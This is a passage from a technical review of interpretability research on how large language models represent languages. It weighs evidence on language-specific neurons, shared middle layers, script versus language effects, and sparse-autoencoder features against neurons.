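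Brinkmann and colleagues also removed the features that were influential in at least two languages. Classifier accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 percent, so a small group accounts for most of the effect. This experiment measures damage to the classifiers, not to the text the model generates. The SAEs were also trained mostly on English text. The researchers checked that the SAEs reconstruct other languages well, but they may still contain few features for grammar that English lacks, which would make sharing look more common than it is.

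### Finding opposites in three languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It traced the answer through features extracted with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. Together they activated features for largeness, and the model then expressed that concept in the language of the question.

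The researchers tested this account by replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. This is much better evidence of a common function than shared activity is, because one change had the same effect on meaning in all three languages. However, the replacement required activations about six times their usual level. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers treated as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuit diagrams.

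The results for neurons on a similar task are less tidy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons spread throughout the model in a multilingual antonym task. Some of these neurons seem to handle narrow matters such as Arabic prefixes.

Anthropic also compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller, unnamed model. This comparison covered only two models, which may differ in more than size.

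Other evidence on size is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no clear trend across BLOOMZ models from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that the larger XLM-R shares fewer neurons across languages than the smaller one, perhaps because a small model has to reuse what it learns. Their significance tests only partly support that conclusion. The proportion of language pairs with significant overlap is lower in the larger model for 11 of the 14 categories, but it rises from 51 to 74 percent for number and from 27 to 70 percent for part of speech. Those two categories make up almost half of the comparisons.

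### Four stages from input to output

If the middle of a model is shared, the mix of neurons should change from layer to layer. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), Zhang, Lai and colleagues track this change with three classes of neurons. They adjust LAPE so that it also finds neurons that are very active in several languages:

score = entropy − λ × (highest activation probability in any language)

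With λ = 2, for example, a neuron active on 90 percent of tokens in five languages and never in five others has an entropy of 1.61 and a score of −0.19. One active on 10 percent of tokens in only two languages has an entropy of 0.69 and a score of 0.49. The new score therefore ranks the strong five-language neuron first, whereas entropy alone would rank the weak two-language neuron first.

They keep Tang and colleagues' two cut-offs, one for scores and one for activation probabilities, and count the languages in which each selected neuron passes the activation-probability cut-off. A neuron that passes in one language is language-specific, and one that passes in two to nine is language-related (a multi-language neuron). Neurons with high activation probabilities in all ten languages are general, or shared.

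Zhang and colleagues mainly studied Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics in ten languages. Language-specific and language-related neurons are common in its first layers and nearly vanish in the middle layers, where general neurons dominate. Near the end, language-specific and language-related neurons peak again, while general neurons reach their lowest point. Zhang and colleagues interpret these three stages much as Tang and colleagues did: the model converts the input into a common form, reasons in that form and converts the result back. General neurons become most numerous in the last layer, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate fourth stage. They suggest that it reflects a vocabulary common to all languages.

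The first three stages agree with an earlier account by Zhao and colleagues. The fourth depends on a single layer and may be partly a result of the material used. Zhang and colleagues measured activations on worked solutions to maths problems, which contain the same digits and equations in every language, so some of the general neurons in the last layer may be neurons for writing numbers.

These classes are more stable than those of Wang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues switched to another set of maths problems, 81 percent of the language-specific neurons and 92 percent of the language-related ones stayed the same. The findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues classify a neuron by one token of one question, while Zhang and colleagues average over a whole dataset.

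Multi-language neurons are the larger group. Languages other than English average 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method on three newer models and likewise finds that Chinese shares more neurons with other languages, most often Japanese, than it has of its own. English again has far fewer of both kinds, with 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons in the Mistral model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that nearly all other languages use the neurons English relies on.

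### Whether the shared middle is English

That suspicion raises the question of whether the common form in the middle layers is neutral between languages or a form of English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied this in Llama 2 with the logit lens. This technique takes the residual stream in a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's vector into next-token probabilities. It shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

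One of their prompts asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent, "flower", has a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rises sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtakes it only towards the end. The same pattern appears across a set of Chinese words and with German, French and Russian.

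Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and that the model doesn't translate everything into English first. The logit lens turns any vector into words from the vocabulary, so it would show "flower" even for a concept that is merely closer to the English word.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar give English a larger role, concluding that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that the models first produce representations close to English for words that carry much of the meaning. Steering the models also worked better with vectors computed from English than with vectors computed from the language of the text.

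Anthropic's experiment supports an intermediate position, in which the middle layers are shared and English is their default. The features for largeness were active in all three languages, but their direct effect on the output was often stronger for the English words "large" and "big" than for the French and Chinese ones. This position is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, though the English default may be a result of training. A model trained mostly on another language might lean towards that one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* offers a small hint of this. English shares the most multi-language neurons with French and Spanish in Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3, but with Chinese in Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese developer.

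### Moving into and out of the shared space

Most of the evidence about English concerns whole vectors or features. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that particular neurons move these vectors into and out of the shared space. They tested Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three models, including Llama 3 8B.

For each layer they compute the average vector C of the space that a sentence should move towards. A neuron adds its activation a times its output weights v to the stream vector h, and its score is the average over many sentences of

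cos(h + a·v, C) − cos(h, C)

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For example, if h is (1, 0) and C is (1, 1), the similarity is 0.71. A neuron that adds (0, 0.5) raises it to 0.95 and scores 0.24. In layers 1 to 20 they look for inbound neurons, which move sentences towards the shared space, and in layers 21 to 32 for outbound neurons, which move them towards a particular language.

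Languages share many inbound neurons. In Llama 3, the Jaccard overlap between two languages' top 1,000 inbound neurons ranges from 0.39 for Japanese and Dutch to 0.75 for Dutch and Italian. Outbound neurons overlap less, from 0.23 to 0.51, and their activations correlate more strongly with one language. Tezuka and Inoue think that many of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies are outbound neurons. If so, language-specific neurons and shared middle layers are parts of the same mechanism.

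To test whether inbound neurons matter, they set the top 1,000, about 0.2 percent of the network, to zero. Inside the model, translations of the same sentence were then hardly more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, especially for Japanese and Korean. They also asked the model factual questions and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table covers questions on which Llama 3 originally scored above 0.5.

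| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inbound neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the neurons are essential for reasoning. Their measurements show that Dutch and Italian are close to English from the first layers and need little transfer, while Japanese and Korean start far away. If blocking the transfer caused the damage, the damage should be greatest in Japanese and Korean, but it is smallest there. The inbound neurons may therefore do something else that answers depend on, such as helping to recall facts. The experiment also cannot settle whether the shared space is English, because Tezuka and Inoue assume that it is and calculate its centre from English sentences and their translations.

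## The view that neurons follow script and tokens, not language

A neuron that is active on Hindi text but not on English text may be responding to Hindi as a language or only to Devanagari letters. Most of the tests described so far can't distinguish the two, because Hindi and English also differ in script, tokens, token frequency and the number of tokens per sentence.

Suppose a neuron is active on 90 percent of the tokens that contain Devanagari and on 1 percent of all other tokens. Its LAPE across Hindi, English, French and Chinese would be 0.18, far below the maximum of 1.39, so it would count as specific to Hindi. Adding Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, would raise the LAPE to 0.78, and the neuron would count as specific to both languages. It would rarely activate on Hindi written in Latin letters.

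Ablation doesn't settle whether neurons follow a language or its script. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neurons most selective for Chinese raised NLL by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. The paper presents this as a language-specific effect, but ablating neurons that respond to Chinese characters could produce the same result.

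### Neurons for single tokens

Some neurons respond to tokens alone. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it was active at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens occurred. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. More than 80 percent of the detectors add a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which probably helps clear the current word from the residual stream while the model predicts the next one.

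These detectors are too narrow to pass Tang and colleagues' test. The script view requires neurons that respond the same way to a whole class of tokens, such as fragments of Devanagari. Descriptions of language neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* often mention such classes, for example Greek tokens with certain vowel combinations.

### Japanese neurons in a Persian model

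*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. It found neurons specific to Japanese in almost every layer, a moderate number for Hindi and Russian, and few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. ParsBERT can hardly have learned to process Japanese, so its Japanese-specific neurons probably respond to unfamiliar characters.

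The method itself makes this outcome more likely. English, French, German and Turkish all use Latin letters, so a neuron that responds to those letters has a high LAPE, while one that responds to Japanese characters has a LAPE near zero. A neuron that responds to a script is therefore more likely to be classed as language-specific when fewer of the compared languages use that script.

This may also have affected the counts in *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which covers 21 languages in Llama 3.1. Chinese has 681 neurons, Hindi 781 and Tibetan 1,492, while the published percentages imply only about 380 for Swedish and 330 for Dutch. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each set. The two languages have nearly the same alphabet, but also similar vocabulary and grammar, so the overlap doesn't show which of these the neurons respond to.

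### Writing Hindi in Latin letters

Romanization changes a sentence's script but keeps its words and their order. Verma and colleagues used it to test what language-specific units respond to in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They took parallel sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. A program romanized the sentences in non-Latin scripts twice, once with diacritics and once in unaccented letters.

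They then selected units separately for the original text and for each romanized version. They selected neurons using LAPE with Tang and colleagues' cut-offs. They selected SAE features using a similar score, and also required each feature to be active in 98 percent of the sentences and on 10 percent of the tokens of at least one language. If the selected units represented Hindi itself, native and romanized Hindi should yield nearly the same set.

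The sets of units selected for native-script and romanized text usually have a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features, and the overlap between the romanized sets and the English set is near zero. Even removing the diacritics replaces many of the selected units. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units are bound to script and that romanized text has its own representation, separate from both native text and English.

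The overlap also varies by layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9, while the overlap for SAE features stays low throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the overlap for SAE features also rises in the middle layers, so it doesn't stay low across layers in every model.

Verma and colleagues call the sets almost disjoint, which is too strong for the larger Llama model. Average overlap is about 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.25 in the 8-billion one. If the sets are equal in size, the share of neurons they have in common rises from 20 to 40 percent. Two random sets, each containing 1 percent of the neurons, would have an overlap of only about 0.005. Verma and colleagues stress that the separation persists in larger models, but in the Llama models it also weakens.

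### Whether the models understand the romanized text

Low overlap would be less interesting if romanized text were simply too strange for the models. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues asked them to translate native and romanized sentences into English. They scored the results with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference by the similarity of their word vectors. These are some of the scores for the two larger models:

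| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The models capture the meaning of romanized Russian well and romanized Hindi partly, but they lose most of it in romanized Japanese and Urdu. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since many Chinese characters have the same romanized spelling. Automatic romanization of Hindi can also differ from the spellings people type in messages. Russian therefore provides the most convincing evidence. Verma and colleagues report that the separation persists in Russian too, where unfamiliar input can't easily explain it.

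### Selecting the neurons again each time

Another problem is that the overlap compares two selections, so a neuron can drop out of a set without responding any differently to its language. For example, romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues find English neurons that belong only to the native set. These neurons must have dropped out because the other languages changed. Once Hindi, Russian and Chinese are in Latin letters too, a neuron for Latin letters is active in every language and no longer has a low LAPE. The test therefore excludes the neurons that romanized Hindi and English are most likely to share, which helps to explain why they have almost no selected neurons in common.

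Which neurons are selected also depends on the test. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that LAPE and another activity test select mostly different neurons for the same languages. A more direct experiment would keep the native Hindi set fixed and measure how active its neurons are on romanized Hindi.

Verma and colleagues' second experiment shuffled the words within each sentence and selected the units again, which gives some idea of how much difference reselection makes. The overlap was about 0.6 on average and above 0.7 for several languages with distinctive scripts, so reselection doesn't by itself reduce the overlap to 0.25. The control is imperfect because shuffling leaves every language in its own script, while romanization puts them all into one.

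They take the shuffling result as evidence that the units depend on tokens more than on syntax. But the result doesn't count against language neurons, since a shuffled French sentence is still recognizably French and should still activate a French neuron. The high scores for Chinese, Japanese and Thai also need some caution, because these languages don't put spaces between words, and a program that shuffled text at spaces would barely change their sentences.

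Verma and colleagues also used regressions to test whether a neuron's average activation in each language predicts typological properties, such as language family, syntax and sound system. The neurons shared by the native and romanized sets predicted these properties best. This suggests that, alongside the script-bound neurons, a smaller group carries more abstract information about languages. But each regression has only one data point per language, and the reported scores are the best across many properties, so some of the high values may be due to chance.

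### Which neurons the output depends on

To find out which neurons matter for the output, Verma and colleagues intervened on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language. They replaced activations on Hindi text with average activations from English text, and vice versa. In the table below, native-only neurons belong only to the native-script set, while script-invariant neurons belong to both the native-script and romanized sets. Each cell gives perplexity after replacement divided by perplexity before.

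| Text and neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native-only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, script-invariant | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, native-only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, script-invariant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Verma and colleagues conclude in their main text that generation depends most on units that stay the same when script or word order changes. For script, the table suggests the opposite. Native-only neurons have the larger effect in five of the six comparisons, all except Hindi in Gemma, and Verma and colleagues conclude in the appendix that script-related neurons matter most. Set size may explain some of the difference, because an overlap of 0.11 between sets of equal size means there are about four times as many native-only neurons as script-invariant ones.

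Their conclusion about invariance fits the shuffling experiment better. When they zeroed the neurons that survived shuffling, Hindi perplexity rose by a factor of 2.8 in the smaller Llama and 4.3 in the larger. Some of the resulting text mixed scripts within a word, such as "Lockwood" written as a Devanagari letter followed by "ockwood". These neurons are insensitive to word order, but the errors suggest they are closely involved in keeping to one script. The experiments therefore give no good reason to treat invariance to word order and invariance to script as the same property.

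The perplexity ratios are hard to trust. Replacing the native-only Hindi neurons cut perplexity by more than two thirds in the smaller Llama model and multiplied it by almost eight in the larger one. Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller model switching to fluent English, and the rise partly to the larger model switching to languages such as Bengali. The first explanation works only if they measured perplexity on the text the model generated, because a model that has switched to English should have a higher perplexity on fixed Hindi sentences.

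The baseline perplexity is also strangely high. The smaller Llama's English perplexity rose by 272, or 11.6 percent, which implies a starting value of about 2,350. A working model of this size should have a perplexity in the tens at most on ordinary English prose. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons changed Chinese perplexity by a factor of 0.15 in one comparison and 3.15 in another. Verma and colleagues' significance tests account for variation between sentences but not for this variation between random sets of neurons. The mixed-script words are probably more informative than the ratios.

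### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian is a better test than romanized Hindi because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and converting between them loses almost nothing. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features active on Serbian sentences in both alphabets, using five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, and its same-script figures also include English pairs.

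| Pair of sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the alphabet affects the features slightly less than rewording the sentence does. For unrelated sentences, changing the alphabet makes no visible difference, while changing the language lowers feature overlap from 0.28 to 0.19. This suggests that some features respond to Serbian in either alphabet. Larger models separate identical sentences from unrelated ones more clearly. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two alphabets has an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, the figures are 0.65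 and 0.21.

These results are compatible with those of Verma and colleagues because the two studies count different features. Karne counts every active feature, and many of these presumably concern the content of the sentence. Verma and colleagues count only features that distinguish languages, which are the most likely to depend on script. Karne's evidence is also fairly thin, since Karne used 30 sets of sentences, measured features only at the last token and ran no interventions. If the sentences end in a full stop, the last token is the same in both alphabets, which would raise the overlap.

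### Changing the script and keeping the language

Experiments that change a model's output also separate script from language. *The Latin Substrate* took 900 sentences in Hindi and in Arabic and calculated the difference between a model's average vectors for the native and romanized versions. The researchers added this difference to the residual stream in every layer while the model generated text. Given a question about time management in Devanagari, Llama 3.1 8B then answered in romanized Hindi. Adding a direction averaged over Hindi and Arabic also changed output in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script to Latin letters in most cases. These models therefore represent the choice between Latin and other scripts at least partly separately from the choice of language.

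Attention also helps determine which script the model uses. The researchers copied the activations of five attention heads, mostly in late layers, from runs on native-script Hindi into runs on romanized Hindi. The model wrote Devanagari on every test prompt when they did this throughout the answer, and on 36 percent of prompts when they did it only for the first token. Disabling the ten most influential heads changed only 20 percent of native-script answers to Latin letters, so other components can also maintain the script. The researchers don't rule out that neurons compute the signal and these heads pass it on.

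In speech recognition, the input has no script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) studies recordings of Serbian, which a model can transcribe in Latin or Cyrillic, and of Mandarin, which it can transcribe in traditional or simplified characters.

Hindi and Urdu seem to offer another natural but imperfect test, since they share much of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but differ in more than script. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) trained models to rate translations and measured how well their ratings agreed with human ones. On Hindi, the model trained for Hindi reached a correlation of 0.58 and the one trained for Urdu reached 0.48. On Urdu, the two performed almost equally, at 0.39 and 0.40. Differences in vocabulary or in the quality of the human ratings might explain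 these results, so a neuron that distinguishes Hindi from Urdu need not be responding to script.

Errors in Urdu output again suggest that a model can produce the right meaning in the wrong script. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba sometimes put Devanagari characters inside Urdu words in place of letters with similar sounds. DeepSeek's model also inserted whole Chinese and Russian words that fitted the meaning of the sentence, such as the Chinese word for "serious".

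### Two copies of English

A stricter control compares two versions of English that differ only in their tokens. Researchers duplicate a model's vocabulary and encode some of the training text with the second copy, so the two versions share no tokens but have the same grammar, word frequencies and number of tokens per sentence. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) also used this method.

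Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters in this way. They added invented facts to the training text, varied how often each fact appeared in each version, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For questions in version A, they fitted

accuracy = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

where N_A and N_B count how often a fact appeared in versions A and B. The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A. If an appearance in A raises accuracy by 0.2 points and one in B raises it by 0.01, the score is 5 percent.

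The transfer score was −2.6 percent in the smaller model and −1.5 percent in the larger, which Gaber and colleagues treat as no transfer. They then forced matching tokens in the two versions of English to share part of their embeddings. Transfer reached 8.6 percent when the tokens shared 20 percent of each embedding, and 82.7 percent when they shared half. Different tokens are therefore enough to keep a model from applying what it learned in one version to the other.

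This is the cleanest evidence on tokens, but it concerns knowledge, not neurons. It also makes the two versions more separate than real languages are, because even digits and punctuation have different tokens in each. Serbian text in Latin and Cyrillic shares these tokens, which may help Gemma connect the two alphabets. Tokens don't explain everything about real languages either. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, transfer between English and Arabic rose from 0.9 percent to at most 12.6 percent.

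### Languages with the same alphabet

Tang and colleagues found thousands of neurons each for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian in the largest Llama 2. Script can't explain how these neurons distinguish the four languages, since all of them use Latin letters. Tokens might still explain it, because a neuron could respond to accented letters or common French word endings.

Researchers also have to control for token frequency. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) trained Dutch–English models in which words spelled alike in both languages had either one shared embedding or a separate one for each language. With a shared embedding, these words became easier to predict than words found in only one language, even when their meanings differed in Dutch and English. Most of this effect came from frequency, since shared words appear more often in bilingual training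 data. A neuron that seems to serve both languages may therefore be responding only to frequent tokens.

The best way to tell whether a neuron follows language or tokens is to compare its activity on the same token in different contexts. The Go code neuron that Gurnee and colleagues described responds differently to the word "return" depending on context, so it must use the surrounding text. The same test works for human languages with words such as "table", which French and English spell alike. If a French neuron is active on "table" in French sentences but not in English ones, neither script nor the token itself can explain the difference.

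## The view that features are a better unit than neurons

A search for a French neuron can fail even if the model represents French well. Suppose French text raises the activations of 100 neurons by 0.5 each, and each activation varies from token to token, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. No single neuron identifies French reliably, because its activation shifts by only half a standard deviation. But if a classifier adds the 100 activations with a weight of 0.1 each, French raises the sum by 5, while the standard deviation of the sum is still 1, so the sum separates French from other text almost perfectly.

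On the feature view, models store much of what they represent in combinations of neurons, which is why single neurons look mixed. An SAE should separate languages and concepts better than single neurons do because it identifies these combinations. Armstrong and colleagues' findings on school subjects fit this account, since the models represented the subjects without reserving neurons for them.

The example only shows that some combination of neurons can work better than any one of them. Whether the features an SAE finds are better than neurons is an empirical question. A fair comparison needs the same model, the same number of units and the same data, and few studies meet all three conditions.

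### Scoring how monolingual a feature is

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs decompose the residual stream at each layer. The researchers ran 100 sentences through the models in ten languages, all translations of one another, and gave each feature a monolinguality score for each language:

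ν = (mean activation in that language) − (average of the mean activations in the other nine)

One feature in layer 10 of the smaller Gemma has a mean activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 on Thai. Its mean is below 1 on Vietnamese and Arabic and zero on the four European languages. Its means on the nine languages other than Chinese average 1.10, so ν for Chinese is 16.51 − 1.10, or about 15.4. For most languages, the top feature scores far higher than the second.

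Because ν is a difference, it favours features with large activations. A feature with a mean of 100 on Chinese and 80 on everything else would score 20 and rank above the one just described, although it hardly distinguishes Chinese. LAPE has the opposite weakness, since it does not measure the size of activations.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether these features respond only to tokens. They had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more after a Spanish beginning than it did alone, and it activated the feature for its own language less. The noun's tokens were the same in both cases, so the features must depend on context. They also depend on the tokens, because a Spanish noun in the same position activated the Spanish feature even more strongly. The test used only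 five sentences per language, and it doesn't favour features over neurons, since the Go neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found is also sensitive to context.

### Why removing two features does more than removing each

To remove a feature, Deng and colleagues subtract from the residual stream vector x everything that lies along the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This differs from setting the feature's strength to zero in the SAE, because it also removes whatever other features contribute along d. For example, another feature's contribution of (0.6, 0.8) would shrink to (0, 0.8).

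Deng and colleagues found that removing a language's top two features raised NLL much more in that language than in the others, by amounts that varied greatly between layers. They tested no neurons, and removing two features can't be compared with removing two neurons, because a direction in the residual stream combines what all the earlier layers, including their attention, have added along it. The small number of features is therefore less remarkable than it may sound.

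In some layers, removing both French features raised French NLL by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues call the French result synergy but don't explain it. The two features may be redundant. If later layers can detect French from either feature alone, NLL would rise little until both were removed.

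The effect could also arise because NLL is nonlinear in the log-odds, even if the two features contribute independently. Suppose the model is choosing between a French token and an English one, and the log-odds in favour of the French token are 4. The NLL is then ln(1 + e^(−4)), or 0.02. If each feature contributes 3 to the log-odds, removing one leaves 1 and an NLL of 0.31. Removing both leaves −2, which makes the English token more likely, and an NLL of 2.13. The joint increase of 2.11 is more than three times the sum of the separate increases, 0.59. A larger joint increase is therefore weak evidence that the features work together.

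The features don't always belong to one language either. In six layers of the smaller Gemma, the second French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish.

### SAE-LAPE and the test against fastText

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features and compared features with neurons in the same models. Their main model is Llama 3.2 1B, with an SAE on the output of each feed-forward block. Each SAE has 131,072 features, of which at most 32 can be active on any token.

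Tang and colleagues' cut-offs don't suit such sparse activations, because the 95th percentile of activation probabilities is only 0.0007. SAE-LAPE computes the same entropy but replaces the cut-offs with the two activity conditions that Verma and colleagues also used (10 percent of tokens and 98 percent of examples in some language). A feature that meets both conditions is treated as specific to every language in which its activation probability is at least half its highest, and the method keeps only features specific to one language. For example, a feature active on 40 percent of Hindi tokens, 15 percent of Thai tokens and 2 percent of all others is specific to Hindi. If it were active on 25 percent of Thai tokens, it would be specific to both languages and be discarded.

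Of about 2.1 million features, 540 meet these conditions in at least one of 15 languages, most of them in the middle and late layers. To identify the language of a text, Andrylie and colleagues count how often each language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then choose the language with the highest total. On the WiLI-2018 benchmark, the features performed slightly worse than fastText, a text classifier often used for language identification. The same procedure with LAPE neurons performed poorly in Llama, but in Gemma 2, neurons and features were both broadly comparable to fastText.

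The comparison uses the same model and test texts for both kinds of unit but selects the units differently. LAPE picks the most specific 1 percent of neurons, about 1,300 in this model, while the 540 features are the most specific 0.03 percent of a pool 16 times as large. Neurons can also belong to several languages. Counting active units also favors features, because a feature is at zero on most tokens, whereas a gated neuron may have a slightly positive gate for no particular reason. A fair test would use as many single-language neurons as features and set a higher threshold for activity. The result in Gemma suggests that the advantage of features depends on the model and may be partly due to the selection.

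Andrylie and colleagues also suppressed each language's units by subtracting a tenth of their maximum contribution at every token. They report changes in perplexity, which make the damage to Turkish look large because its perplexity is high to begin with. Converted with the baseline perplexities they publish, some of their results correspond to these increases in NLL:

| Units suppressed | Features, own language | Features, worst-hit other language | Neurons, own language | Neurons, worst-hit other language |
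|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Hindi | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Portuguese | 2.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Russian | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Thai | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The features look much more selective than the neurons. Suppressing the Thai features harms Thai ten times as much as any other language, while suppressing the Thai neurons harms Bulgarian more than Thai. Suppressing the Russian features, though, has little effect on anything. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because nobody matched the total amount that the two interventions subtract.

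Suppressing the neurons for Bulgarian, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Thai raises Turkish perplexity by 17 to 20 points, and the six sets also have similar effects on other languages. They probably share many neurons, perhaps ones that respond to text in non-Latin scripts. SAE-LAPE would exclude such units because they belong to several languages. Part of the contrast in the table may therefore be between single-language and multi-language units rather than between features and neurons.

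Even the selected features are not always easy to interpret. One Turkish feature is more active on verb endings in Romance languages than on Turkish, and a Japanese feature responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. GPT-4.1 described some Korean features as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but that description fits only the text that activates them most. To be selected, those features had to be active in at least 98 percent of the examples, few of which can have been about King Sejong.

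### From the Golden Gate Bridge to image features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described what is now the best-known SAE feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, both in pictures and in text in several languages. The feature carries one meaning across languages and modalities, but a single example can't show how common such features are.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how single-meaning a unit is. They studied CLIP, a model that gives matching images and captions similar vectors and whose image encoder is part of LLaVA. Their score rests on the idea that the images which activate a unit should resemble each other. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so that aₙ is its value on image n, and take the similarity sₘₙ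 of each pair of images from another vision model. The score is an average weighted by activation:

score = Σ aₘaₙsₘₙ / Σ aₘaₙ

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but selective features would then score far below the reported values of up to 1.) A feature that is fully active on two koala photographs with a similarity of 0.9, and on nothing else, scores 0.9. If it is also fully active on a picture of a ruler, which has a similarity of 0.1 to each koala photograph, the score drops to 0.37.

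The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01, while the best feature in an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the SAE design. About 90 percent of the features in an SAE of that width scored better than the original units. This comparison uses one model, equal numbers of units and the same images, so it meets all three conditions.

The comparison by Pach and colleagues still doesn't settle the matter for feed-forward neurons, because what they call neurons are single coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or final output. A feed-forward neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which gives some reason to expect the network to use it as a separate unit. No such function applies to a single coordinate of the residual stream, so coordinates are easier for features to outperform.

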